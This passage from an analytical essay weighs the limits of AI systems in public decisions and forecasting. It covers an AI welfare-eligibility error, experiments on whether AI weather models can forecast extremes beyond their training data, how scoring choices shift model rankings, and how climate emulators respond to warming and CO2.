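Neither view fully answers another complaint, that decisions can be accurate on average and still be unjust to the people they affect. The World Bank describes a 67-year-old widow who was entitled to subsidised grain. A government AI system confused her late husband, a street vendor, with a restaurant owner who shared part of his name, and refused her the grain. Journalists and civil society groups later found thousands of wrongful exclusions. The government had introduced the system as a more transparent and accountable alternative to leaving the choice to officials.

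If the officials had wrongly excluded even more people, that would be a reason to prefer the AI, but it would not help the widow. She had a legal right to the grain. To claim it, she needed to know why the government had refused her, and she needed someone with the power to correct the mistake. The World Bank says that citizens have few formal ways to challenge decisions made with AI, and that private suppliers may not have to let outsiders inspect their code or data.

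A comparison of officials and an AI system should also count the errors that remain after appeals. Suppose officials wrongly reject 100 of 1,000 households entitled to food aid, and an appeal office restores aid to 60 of them, leaving 40 without it. If an AI system wrongly rejects only 50 but nobody can appeal, it makes half as many errors and still leaves 10 more households without aid.

Even if appeals never changed the number of errors, many people would think the state owes an explanation to someone whose food it withholds. A correctly rejected household has this claim too, because without reasons it can't tell whether the decision was correct. But explanations and appeals take staff and time, and in an emergency the delay leaves people hungry for longer. A government could pay first and review doubtful cases afterwards, though some payments would go to people who don't qualify.

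The demand for a say is about who sets a system's goals. In *Is filling data holes the key to climate justice?* (Gates Cambridge, 2023), Ramit Debnath argues that the digital information available to AI mostly reflects the priorities of people with access to technology, such as scientists and businesses in rich countries, while the experiences of indigenous communities in poorer countries are often missing. In the drought example, the ministry pays the 20 for protection, but farmers suffer the loss of 100. A ministry looking after its own budget would act less often than the farmers want, even if more rainfall data improved the forecast.

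This complaint has more force for aid than for weather, because a forecast of a hurricane's path doesn't become more accurate if people on the coast can appeal against it or consent to it. But those people have an interest in how high the risk must be before the authorities order them to leave, and in who gets transport first.

### Facts that would change the answer

Many people hold more than one of these views. The cyclone study by Sun and colleagues supports the data-limits argument, yet Hassanzadeh, who co-wrote it, also promotes AI forecasting for countries that lack good forecasts. He says in the University of Chicago's *Could AI models forecast extreme weather events* that replacing all physics-based weather models with AI "would be dangerous" and that experts must stay involved. These positions are consistent because a model can fail on storms unlike any it has seen, improve a farmer's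 planting decision and still need to be used alongside a physics-based model. The World Bank likewise urges developing countries to adopt AI quickly and to put safeguards in place before they do.

The practical disagreements that remain depend largely on facts:

- Can AI models forecast weather more extreme than any in their training data? If they can't, the droughts they miss may be the costliest. The evidence seems to conflict. Wessel and colleagues found that two AI ensembles beat the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on record heat, while *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* found that the same centre's physics-based ensemble clearly beat its AI ensemble before statistical correction. They tested different AI models, and the second comparison was not limited to extremes.
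- How quickly do models trained on the past climate become less accurate as it warms? Farmers' experience and historical averages also become less reliable, so an AI model could deteriorate and still be the best choice.
- In places with few measurements, is AI better than the existing forecast or survey, and are there enough local records to find out?
- When a government chooses who receives aid, does a model leave out fewer poor people than a survey, a village committee or an official would, after appeals?
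- Do language models give farmers and officials better advice than they could get elsewhere, and can users recognise the bad answers?
- Can a test reveal in advance the conditions in which a model will fail? The conditional view depends on this, and so does a ministry that wants to know whether its AI forecast will miss the two worst droughts.
- Do human supervisors notice a system's errors in time and correct them, or do they mostly approve what it produces? If they mostly approve it, requiring a person's signature adds delay without adding protection.

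## Can AI forecast weather more extreme than its training data?

One direct test is to remove the most extreme events from a model's training data, retrain it and test it on such events. Sun and colleagues did this with FourCastNet, a deterministic AI weather model from 2022. They measured a cyclone's strength by its air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms, and deleted every moment from 1979 to 2015 when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the training data. They then tested the retrained model on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, about Category 5 strength in the ERA5 dataset.

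Removing a quarter of the data might do harm by itself, so Sun and colleagues trained a control version with every strong cyclone included and the same amount of calmer weather left out. They also trained one version without strong cyclones from the western Pacific and another without those from the North Atlantic. They trained every version five times from different random starting parameters to make sure that no result was a fluke of training. Each of the 25 models took about a week to train on four processors, for a total of about 700 processor-days.

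| Strong cyclones in the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| All | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| All, with a quarter of the data removed from calmer weather | About as good |
| None | Storms stop strengthening near 988 hPa, or weaken |
| None from the western Pacific | Pacific storms strengthen; as good as the full version for 3 of 13 |
| None from the North Atlantic | Atlantic storms strengthen, but less accurately than in the full version |

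In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 mph in a day. The full and control versions both forecast this, about a day late, and nearly all their forecasts had the pressure falling below 970 hPa. Every forecast from the version trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first and then recovering slowly, and the pressure never fell below 980 hPa in five days. A forecaster using that version would have expected a Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output would have suggested otherwise. When Sun and colleagues started the forecasts later, as storms were strengthening from Category 4 to 5, this version weakened them towards the pressures in its training data.

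This test was hard because the model, trained without Category 3 to 5 storms, had to extrapolate from Category 2 to Category 5. A real unprecedented cyclone might exceed earlier ones by only a little. But the forecasts went wrong as soon as the pressure neared 988 hPa, so a smaller jump would probably have caused errors too.

It is less clear how far the result applies to other models. FourCastNet took the least computing power to retrain, and better models have since appeared. Sun and colleagues expect the newer models, including those that produce ensembles, to have the same fault because these models learn in much the same way. But they did not retrain any newer models, and they accept that models may learn to forecast some other kinds of extreme weather from milder examples.

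### Learning from storms elsewhere

The version trained without strong tropical cyclones still saw many pressures below 988 hPa, because deep storms outside the tropics often reach them. Those storms didn't help it forecast strong tropical cyclones because the two kinds of storm work differently. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, and its strongest winds circle close to the centre. Storms at higher latitudes get theirs from temperature contrasts in the atmosphere, and their winds can be fairly light even where the pressure is very low. A model that learns the relation between wind and pressure from one kind of storm therefore learns the wrong relation for the other.

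Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. With none from the western Pacific in its training data, FourCastNet still forecast that all the Pacific test storms would strengthen, many of them to well below 970 hPa. It could instead have learned a separate rule for each ocean, because its inputs contain enough information about local geography. The remaining shortfall may just reflect fewer examples, since the western Pacific accounted for about half of the moments that Sun and colleagues deleted from the training data of the version with no strong cyclones.

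Dubai's 2024 storm gave two newer models a similar test without anyone having to delete data. Google DeepMind's GraphCast and AIFS, the AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, predicted the unprecedented rain up to eight days ahead, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026). *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* suggests that the models applied what they had learned from other regions, which the paper calls "translocation".

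Both studies suggest that AI models can forecast a familiar process in a new place, but neither provides evidence that they can forecast it at a strength that appears nowhere in their training data.

If so, the remedy is to add stronger examples to the training data, since giving rare events more weight can't help when the data contains none. Sun and colleagues suggest generating these examples with a physics-based model. Researchers would run it many times, stop the runs heading for ordinary weather, and make extra copies of those heading for an extreme storm. A fast AI model could help choose which runs to keep. The resulting storms would go into the training data, though nobody yet knows how best to fit them into realistic global weather.

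### Records for heat, cold and wind

Because retraining is expensive, most researchers test finished models on records set after the training period. Zhang and colleagues compared three deterministic AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the European Centre's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. They counted a reading as a record if it was beyond anything in ERA5 for that place and month between 1979 and 2017. The AI models forecast too few heat, cold and wind records and underestimated their size, and the errors were larger for records broken by wider margins. HRES did better. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models are structurally limited in how far they can extrapolate.

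Errors that grow with the margin can have a purely statistical cause, so their resemblance to FourCastNet's behaviour near 988 hPa does not show that the two findings are the same.

### Why a good forecast can look too low

*Beyond the record* illustrates the problem with a place where the old record is 40°C. The best available forecast for tomorrow is a range of outcomes centred on 41°C, with a standard deviation of 1°C. A deterministic model trained on squared error should give the mean, 41°C. Over 1,000 such days, that forecast would be exactly right on average. But suppose that a researcher scores it only on the hottest of them:

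| Days scored | Average temperature on those days | Error of the 41°C forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 41.0°C | None |
| The 841 above 40°C | 41.3°C | 0.3°C too low |
| The 159 above 42°C | 42.5°C | 1.5°C too low |
| The 23 above 43°C | 43.4°C | 2.4°C too low |
| The one or so above 44°C | 44.3°C | 3.3°C too low |

The forecast is the same in every row, and it has no upper limit. The error grows only because the researcher picks days that turned out hotter than anyone could have predicted. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster judged only on the 23 hottest days would do best to forecast 43.4°C every time, but those forecasts would be 2.4°C too hot on average over all thousand days.

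The dilemma removes one argument for a structural limit, but it does not explain why HRES did better, because Zhang and colleagues scored HRES on the same days. Suppose each HRES forecast were a random draw from the range of outcomes. On the 23 hottest days the draws would also average 41°C, since they are unrelated to which days turn out hottest. Their typical error (the root mean square) would be 2.6°C, slightly worse than the constant forecast's 2.4°C, because the scatter of the draws adds to the error. To do better than the AI models, HRES must have tended towards extremes more than random draws would, contained information that the AI models lacked, or had some advantage in the scoring.

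Wessel and colleagues report that HRES was hotter than the average of the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on more than 80% of the heat records of 2022, whereas a random pick would have been hotter only about half the time. They attribute this to comparing a single run with an average. That explains why HRES varies more than the AI models, but not why it is so often hotter than the average when a record is broken.

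### Misses and false alarms

In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the statistician who led the study of records joined three colleagues to examine how much its result depended on the scoring. They tested HRES against GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora on the records of 2022. All four models started from the same data, and the team checked them against the same data. For every 100 records that occurred, pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead, their figures imply the following:

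| Model | Heat | Cold | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 caught, 99 false alarms | 51 caught, 43 false alarms | 38 caught, 62 false alarms |
| GraphCast | 30 caught, 30 false alarms | 30 caught, 18 false alarms | 9 caught, 19 false alarms |
| Aurora | 27 caught, 11 false alarms | 35 caught, 10 false alarms | 10 caught, 6 false alarms |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 caught, 18 false alarms | 6 caught, 4 false alarms | 4 caught, 14 false alarms |

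HRES forecast about 50% more heat records than occurred. Over-forecasting helps on days when a record falls, and a score that covers only those days leaves out the errors it causes on other days. But over-forecasting can't explain why HRES also had smaller errors than the deterministic AI models on days with cold and wind records, because it forecast about the right number of those. Part of the reason may be that the data used to check the forecasts come from the same physics-based system as HRES, which Biegert and colleagues think slightly favours it. The rest is probably a real weakness in the AI models.

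The models' ranking depended on the score used. When Biegert and colleagues measured squared error only on days with a record, as Zhang and colleagues had, HRES generally came first. They then used a score that covers every day but counts only errors involving values beyond the old record. At longer lead times, HRES came last on this score and Aurora was generally best. False alarms made up 65–86% of HRES's total. Misses contributed most to the AI models' totals, except for GraphCast's heat forecasts, where false alarms contributed more.

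The second score isn't neutral either. If a model forecasts 1°C below the record and the actual temperature is 1°C above it, the penalty is 1. If it forecasts 1°C above the record and the actual temperature is 1°C below it, the penalty is 3. Few warning services would want a score that treats a false alarm as three times worse than a missed heatwave.

Which model is better therefore depends on how the cost of acting compares with the harm it prevents. Opening the city's cooling centres costs one unit and prevents five units of harm when a heat record occurs. If the city opened them whenever its model forecast a record, then over 100 records HRES would lead it to open them 152 times and leave it unprepared 47 times, for a combined cost and harm of 152 + 235 = 387 units. The total would be slightly higher with Aurora, at 38 + 365 = 403, and 500 if the centres never opened. If opening them cost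 2.5 units, the total would be 460 with Aurora and 615 with HRES, which is worse than never opening them. The two models break even when protection costs about 23% of the harm it prevents.

These totals treat each forecast as a yes or no, which discards some of its information. Biegert and colleagues found that the four models' forecasts were roughly equally informative about when records would fall, though Pangu-Weather's were somewhat less so. The models differed mainly in how well their forecast values matched the outcomes. A weather service can correct such mismatches. If a model's forecasts of 38°C are often followed by 41°C, forecasters can learn to issue a warning at 38°C. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* applied such a correction to forecasts for 2020, and GraphCast then beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time.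 However, the correction used the same 2020 outcomes as the scoring, so the result measures how useful GraphCast's forecasts could be, not what a weather service would have achieved at the time.

### What ensembles change

An ensemble avoids much of this trouble because it gives a probability of breaking the record. But running a deterministic model many times is not enough. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) ran GraphCast, FuXi and a third AI model from 50 slightly different starting states. They examined Pakistan's floods and China's heatwave of August 2022, as well as extremes worldwide. These ensembles narrowed the gap with the physics-based ensemble but still performed worse, and they forecast extreme heat better than extreme rain. Models designed to produce ensembles did better,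 presumably because changing the starting state can't restore extremes that training has averaged away.

Wessel and colleagues tested two models of this kind, Google's WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast, on heat records over land in 2022. At lead times of up to five days, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. The share was 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast.

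These shares also come only from days when a record was broken, so an ensemble could lower its share just by spreading its members more widely. In Wessel and colleagues' results, for example, a standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to 9–16%, as low as WeatherNext 2's. But the corrected ensemble forecast about 1.4 records for each one that occurred, up from about two for every three before the correction, while WeatherNext 2's total was almost exactly right.

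The Brier score deals with this by including every day. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the record falls and 0.09 if it doesn't, and over many days, forecasting the true probability gives the best (lowest) average score. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 24% better than that of the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, and GenCast's was 21% better. The statistical correction improved the physics-based score by 14%. These scores are stronger evidence for the AI ensembles than the count of misses, though they cover only one variable in one year.

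*Beyond the record* asked whether the advantage lasts when records fall by large margins. It compared four AI ensembles with the physics-based one for heat, cold and wind in 2022, two to ten days ahead. To make a hot desert comparable with a mild coast, it measured each margin in standard deviations of the place's highest (or, for cold, lowest) values for that month from year to year. For heat and wind its main score is

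S = ∫ [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz, taken over all z above the threshold

where F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, x is the value that occurred, and 1(x ≤ z) equals 1 if x was no higher than z and 0 otherwise. Only the part of the forecast beyond the threshold counts, but it counts on every day. In the example with a 40°C record and a forecast centred on 41°C, the penalty is about 1.45 if the day reaches 43°C and about 0.60 if it stays below 40°C.

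In forecasts of heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble at the old record, and 55–62% better at two standard deviations beyond it. The larger gain came mostly from fewer false alarms, because the physics-based ensemble forecast such heat about eight times too often. It does not mean that AI gets better as heat becomes more extreme. Only 28 readings in the year were that far beyond a heat record, and many of those probably belonged to the same few events. On those 28 readings, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ones.

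The results for extreme cold are more convincing. On the 203 readings that far beyond a cold record, all four AI ensembles had lower penalties than the physics-based ensemble for forecasts made two days ahead. WeatherNext 2's average penalty was about half the physics-based ensemble's. The AI forecasts were therefore better on days when extreme cold occurred, which is harder to achieve than avoiding false alarms on other days.

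For wind, three of the four AI ensembles were ahead at the old record, but two of them, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast, were about 5% behind in ten-day forecasts of winds far beyond it. Only ArchesWeatherGen kept its lead throughout. GenCast-mini, a reduced version of GenCast, was behind even at the old record. In ten-day forecasts, it also gave extreme winds nearly seven times the probability that their actual frequency justified, so AI models don't always underestimate the chance of extremes.

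### Checking against different data

The ranking also depends on which dataset researchers treat as the true past weather. Besides ERA5, they can use the European Centre's operational analyses, which are the estimates of current conditions it uses to start its forecasts. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the operational analyses. Only 317,268 were in both, although many of the others were close to each other in place and time.

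WeatherNext 2 and the operational GenCast both finished their training on the operational analyses. They clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against those analyses, but the results against ERA5 were mixed, and the physics-based ensemble won on some measures. In a test on 2020, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 came last against the analyses and first against ERA5. Each model had learned the peculiarities of its training data and scored better for reproducing them.

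Part of the original finding about records also depends on which dataset the forecasts are checked against. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues checked the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the analyses, though HRES also did better when they checked all the models against the analyses. *Beyond the record* repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. On days with heat and cold records, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when checked against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when checked against the analyses. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors whichever dataset was used to identify the records or measure the errors. The evidence that deterministic AI models are weak on records is therefore stronger for wind than for heat.

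Weather stations offer a more independent check, although both datasets use their readings. Against 5,778 stations, Wessel and colleagues again found that the two AI ensembles performed better than the physics-based one. But 50–52% of station heat records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. Some of these misses occur because the forecasts average over squares nearly 30 km wide, and a single thermometer can be hotter than its surroundings. People still experience that local heat, however, and a city that planned only for the hottest member of an AI ensemble would have been unprepared for about half of these records.

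### Cyclones that AI can place but not size

AI models also have trouble forecasting wind strength in tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* assessed position forecasts for 41 tropical cyclones in 2025 that the forecasts tracked well enough to compare. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of these storms, and GenCast did so for 78%. Both also placed the areas of strongest wind more accurately. But at short and medium lead times, both underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble's average error stayed within 10%.

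The training data can explain this difference. Large-scale winds steer a cyclone, and as Sun and colleagues point out, those winds are not rare even when the storm is. A cyclone's peak strength depends on conditions near its centre, where ERA5 understates the wind. FGN and GenCast produced storms about as weak as ERA5's, even after further training on the operational analyses, in which cyclones are stronger. The storms still had a realistic structure, with a rank correlation between wind and pressure of about −0.83, compared with −0.88 in the analyses.

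These results provide little evidence of how well a model would forecast storms unlike those in its training data, because that data included strong cyclones. The evaluation also covered only cyclones that formed, so it could not measure how often the model forecast cyclones that never did. It does show that a model can be a good guide to where people should evacuate even when it is poor at predicting how strong their shelters need to be.

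Forecasters can combine an AI model with a physics-based one so that the AI does not have to produce the extreme value itself. For the floods in North China in July 2023, researchers used Pangu-Weather's forecast of the surrounding weather to drive a detailed regional physics-based model, which calculated the rain. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* reports that, for this one event, the combination gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with three days when a global physics-based model supplied the surrounding weather.

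### When is a record new to the model?

FourCastNet's failure is consistent with the good scores of newer ensembles, because weather that breaks a local record is often still within the training distribution. In July 2022 London was hotter than on any July day in the reference period, but such temperatures are common in southern Spain, and a global model learns from Spanish data too. Wessel and colleagues report that every member of the physics-based ensemble forecast too low a temperature for London, both 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles, particularly GenCast, gave the observed temperature a substantial probability.

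Wessel and colleagues counted any value above the 1979–2017 maximum as a record, but *Beyond the record* notes that the version of WeatherNext 2 behind the 2022 forecasts had learned from data up to 2021. If a town broke its 1979–2017 heat record in 2019 and again, by a little less, in 2022, the second event would count as record-breaking even though the model's training data contained a hotter day there. *Beyond the record* reduces this problem by using records up to 2021, but it could not remove the difference between models, whose training ended in different years.

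Checking a single variable can also make a new event look familiar, because an unusual combination of wind, moisture and pressure may be unlike anything in the training data without breaking any record. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the full state of the atmosphere with the training data, across all regions, before calling an event new. By that standard, the strong cyclones were new to the version of FourCastNet trained without any of them, even though there were many low pressures elsewhere in its data. Nobody has made this comparison for most of the heat records of 2022.

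The evidence therefore supports trusting AI ensembles more to forecast local heat and cold records, because similar weather has probably occurred elsewhere, than to forecast a storm stronger than any on Earth in the past forty years. A warming climate makes some events without precedent anywhere on Earth in that period more likely.

### A test that would settle the dispute

Neither side has run the experiment that would decide between them. Researchers would need to retrain a current AI ensemble without strong examples of one kind of event from anywhere in the world, then test it on strong events of that kind. Withholding a random sample of dates would not be enough because, as *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) points out, the training and test sets can then contain similarly extreme storms. Researchers would also need a control version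 trained with an equal amount of ordinary weather removed instead, as in the FourCastNet experiment. To avoid the forecaster's dilemma, the scores would have to include days when nothing extreme happened. Forecasts should be scored against weather station observations where possible, and the physics-based ensemble should have its usual statistical correction, as it would at a weather service.

The experiment would need to be repeated for heat, rain and wind, because a model might extrapolate for one and not another. One model has already failed the test for cyclones. Extrapolation seems most likely to work for heat, because temperature varies smoothly and many hot days differ from milder ones mainly in degree.

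Forty years of weather contain too few extreme events for a firm answer, so a second version of the test could use a physics-based climate model, which can simulate many centuries of weather. Researchers would train an AI model on forty simulated years and compare the extremes it produces with those in the remaining years. They could use the full simulation to determine how severe a once-in-500-years storm is, then check whether the AI gives such a storm about the right probability. The result would apply only to the simulated atmosphere, whose extreme storms may differ from real ones.

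If an ensemble retrained in this way still gave realistic odds of events beyond its data, the limit that Zhang and colleagues described would apply only to deterministic models, and a weather service could rely on AI ensembles much more widely. If the ensemble's members instead clustered just short of the strongest example left in the training data, as FourCastNet's forecasts did near 988 hPa, its success in forecasting local records would depend on the data including similar weather from elsewhere. The service would then need to keep its physics-based ensemble for storms with no precedent anywhere. Sun and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a model can extrapolate, which is reasonable for hurricane warnings because a wrong forecast of moderate winds could keep people in their homes.

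## Can AI trained on the past climate predict a warmer one?

Forecasters learn within days whether a weather forecast was right, so the developers of an AI weather model can track its errors and retrain it on recent years as the climate warms. An engineer who sizes a dam's spillway for the floods of 2070 can't do this, because nobody will know for decades whether the estimate was right. Planners of sea walls and orchards face the same delay. They all need to know how often floods and heatwaves will occur in conditions nobody has observed, which is different from forecasting record weather a few days ahead.

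The historical record also contains far fewer examples of long-term climate change than of weather. The years from 1979 to 2014 contain over 52,000 six-hour steps, and an AI weather model can learn from every one. But as Beucler and colleagues point out, history contains only one example of the climate's slow response to human influence, and in that example greenhouse gases, airborne particles and other drivers all changed together.

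Standard training gives this slow response very little weight. If the world warms by 0.2°C per decade, the average change in six hours is about 0.00001°C, while the temperature in a single town can change by several degrees in that time. A model could miss the warming entirely and its six-hour forecasts would be almost as accurate.

Physics-based models can't be checked against the climate of 2070 either, and they give different estimates of how much a given rise in carbon dioxide (CO2) will warm the world. But their equations should still hold in a warmer climate, while the relationships an AI model learned from a cooler climate may not.

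### Eight models and one ocean

The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) gave eight models from six research groups the same test, described in *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026). The models were trained on ERA5 data for 1979–2014 and then simulated the atmosphere from late 1978 to the end of 2024, five times each. The researchers supplied the observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice, so the models did not have to predict the ocean. The test period was 2015–2024, although one model, DLESyM, was also trained on the first 18 months of it.

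Most of the models reproduced the average climate of these decades more closely than GFDL-CM4, a conventional physics-based model. But Henn and colleagues scored all the models against ERA5, which favours those trained on it. The AI models also captured how temperature and rainfall around the world respond to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, most with slightly smaller errors than GFDL-CM4. Day-to-day weather in the AI models tended to vary slightly too little, typically by 2–10%, though most of those that predicted rainfall made it vary too much.

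The models did less well on warming. Most underestimated the trends to some degree, even in their training years, and most were too cold in 2015–2024.

Henn and colleagues then raised the sea surface temperature everywhere by 2°C in one experiment and 4°C in another. Nobody knows exactly how the real atmosphere would respond, but physics-based models agree that land should warm more than the sea. Winds spread the extra heat high in the atmosphere fairly evenly over land and sea. Moist air over the sea warms more higher up than at the surface. This difference is smaller in the dry air over land, so the ground has to warm more to match the air above.

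| Model | Warming in 2015–2024 | Land when the sea is warmer |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (two versions) | Captured fairly well | Warms more than the sea |
| DLESyM | Captured fairly well | Warms more than the sea |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Captured fairly well | Warms, but without the extra warming |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Too weak | Cools |
| cBottle-1.3 | Too weak | Cools |
| MD-1.5 | Too weak | Cools |

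The last three also predicted too little warming in the air over the ocean. A ministry that used one of them to choose crops for a warmer climate might wrongly prepare its farmers for cooler summers.

Part of the cause may be how developers fill in sea surface temperature over land, where it has no value. ArchesWeather, cBottle and MD-1.5 used a constant, which stayed the same when the sea warmed. DLESyM used values from the nearest seas, so its land values rose with the ocean, which may have helped it get the right answer. But the filler can't explain everything, because ACE2.1 used none and still cooled the land, while the ArchesWeather models used a constant and did not.

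In this small group, the three models that missed the recent warming were also the three that cooled the land, so a weak historical trend was a useful warning. A good match to the observed trend was less reassuring, as the ArchesWeather models show.

### How carbon dioxide can act as a clock

AIMIP did not allow the models to use CO2 as an input because CO2 has risen steadily throughout the record, so its level reveals the date. In 1997, for example, it was about 363 parts per million. A model given this number can learn to associate it with the great El Niño of that year, an association that has nothing to do with the effect of CO2 on the atmosphere.

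CO2 can also take the credit for warming that reached the air through the ocean. Suppose, in an invented example, that the air warms according to

air warming = a × (ocean warming) + b × (CO2 rise)

with CO2 measured in units that have risen by one for every degree of ocean warming. The true values are a = 1.0 and b = 0.1, so the air has warmed by 1.1°C for each degree in the ocean. A model with a = 0.3 and b = 0.8 fits this history perfectly, as does any other pair that adds up to 1.1. The two formulas separate only when the ocean and CO2 do:

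| Experiment | True warming | Model's warming |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean and CO2 both rise by 4 | 4.4°C | 4.4°C |
| Ocean warms by 4°C, CO2 stays the same | 4.0°C | 1.2°C |
| CO2 rises by 4 units, ocean hasn't warmed yet | 0.4°C | 3.2°C |

Real AI models have made both kinds of error. In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) tested a version of ACE2 trained on simulations of 1940–2020. They let the sea surface warm as it did in reality but held CO2 at its 1979 level, and the model's near-surface air warmed by only about 0.3°C between 1980 and 2020. According to Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, physics-based models still reproduce the historical warming in such experiments, because a warmer ocean heats the air whatever the CO2 level.

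The original ACE2 took CO2 as an input and reproduced the recent warming trend. ACE2.1 lost the trend, and Henn and colleagues think the likely cause is that it was not given CO2. The original's match to the trend was therefore weak evidence that it had learned how the climate warms, and it too simulated cooling over land when researchers warmed the sea by 4°C.

Leaving CO2 out of a model's inputs exposes the problem but doesn't solve it. A planner comparing high and low emissions needs a model whose response to CO2 reflects the physics, and a model without CO2 as an input can't respond to it.

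### Good rainfall, doubtful heat

*The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models to Uniform Sea Surface Temperature* (Bosong Zhang, 2025) compared three of these models, ACE2, NeuralGCM and cBottle, with a physics-based model called AM4 when the sea was 2°C warmer. Surprisingly, all three AI models increased global rainfall by roughly the 3% per degree that physics-based models give. On the wettest one day in a thousand in the tropics, rainfall rose by 4.6% per degree in AM4, 4.5% in cBottle, 3.8% in NeuralGCM and 3.1% in ACE2. At 2°C of warming, a downpour of 100 mm would become about 109 mm in AM4 and 106 mm in ACE2.

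Rainfall predictions may transfer well to a warmer climate because a model can learn the relevant physics from today's weather. It can learn that warm air holds more water vapour by comparing a warm day with a cool one, or the tropics with Europe. It can also learn that very moist air brings heavy rain. But some of the agreement came from errors that cancelled. In a warmer climate, heavy rain should begin only at a higher level of moisture. In some of the AI models, this threshold rose too little, which added rain, and the heaviest rain increased too little, which reduced it. Such errors may not cancel over a single river basin, even if they do in a global average.

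Only NeuralGCM got the extra warming of the land about right. ACE2 predicted that some land would warm and the rest would cool. cBottle predicted too little warming over land, and its retrained version in AIMIP predicted cooling. A planner could therefore get different answers from two versions of the same model.

The most serious fault was in cBottle's energy budget. A warmer planet should lose more heat to space than it gains, which eventually stops the warming. In cBottle, a warmer sea made the planet reflect so much less sunlight that it gained energy overall. If the model's ocean had been free to respond, it would have kept warming without limit. A test that fixed ocean temperatures and measured only rainfall would not reveal this fault.

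### A test from 6,000 years ago

Warming experiments expose a model to both new temperatures and new patterns. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (Subel and Zanna, 2026) separates the two by using the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago. The Earth's orbit was slightly different then, which changed the timing and strength of the seasons, but ocean temperatures stayed almost entirely within the range of the pre-industrial climate.

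Subel and Zanna trained AI emulators of the ocean on about 290 years of a physics-based simulation of the pre-industrial climate. They then gave the emulators the winds, surface heating and sunlight from the same physics-based model's simulation of the mid-Holocene, and compared the results with that simulation. The emulators reproduced much of the new seasonal pattern. In the upper 500 metres of the Pacific, their change had a correlation of 0.87 with the true change, though it was about two-thirds as large. They failed to reproduce the slow cooling of the deeper ocean, and over the Atlantic as a whole they had almost no skill.

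The test also showed how hard it is to choose a good model in advance. Developers usually save several versions during training and keep the one with the lowest error on held-back data. Most of the versions tested had errors between 0.18°C and 0.36°C, but they differed greatly in how well they reproduced the mid-Holocene changes. Lower errors did not consistently go with better responses. Across four emulators, the rank correlation between error and skill in the Atlantic ranged from −0.5, a modest link in the expected direction, to +0.7, which means that versions with larger errors tended to respond better.

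Longer training could also make predictions worse. In the Pacific, the pre-industrial emulators' correlation with the true response was mostly between 0.4 and 0.7 early in training but later fell to averages of 0.21 and 0.12. Subel and Zanna noticed this only because they had the mid-Holocene simulation to compare with.

### Building in the physics

One remedy is a hybrid model, which calculates some processes from physical equations and learns the rest. NeuralGCM solves the equations for large-scale winds and learns the effects of clouds, rain and other processes too small for its grid. It was among the best models in AIMIP. In Bosong Zhang's comparison, it was the closest to AM4 and reproduced the strong warming high above the tropics that ACE2 and cBottle largely missed.

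NeuralGCM's equations of motion probably helped, but the evidence isn't conclusive. NeuralGCM was also trained differently from the other models, and DLESyM warmed the land realistically without such equations. NeuralGCM also cooled the stratosphere (the layer above the weather) too much, far more than AM4 did.

In another test of hybrid emulators, Stanley-Clamp and colleagues trained 336 models on data from particular seasons and regions and evaluated them on other seasons. Errors generally grew as the test data became less like the training data, whatever the model's design. The researchers conclude that no current emulator has learned the physics well enough to generalise. Their experiment is too narrow to establish that for every emulator, and a change of season is not the same as a rise in CO2, but it shows that adding some physics doesn't remove the problem.

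A hybrid model uses the large-scale equations of a physics-based model, which are the best-tested part, but it also uses the same coarse grid. NeuralGCM's grid squares are about 300 km wide. The learned part represents clouds, and physics-based models already disagree about how clouds will respond to warming. Gavin Schmidt reports that learned components still crash or give nonsensical results more often than conventional ones, and that most hybrids remain experimental.

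### Training on climates that never existed

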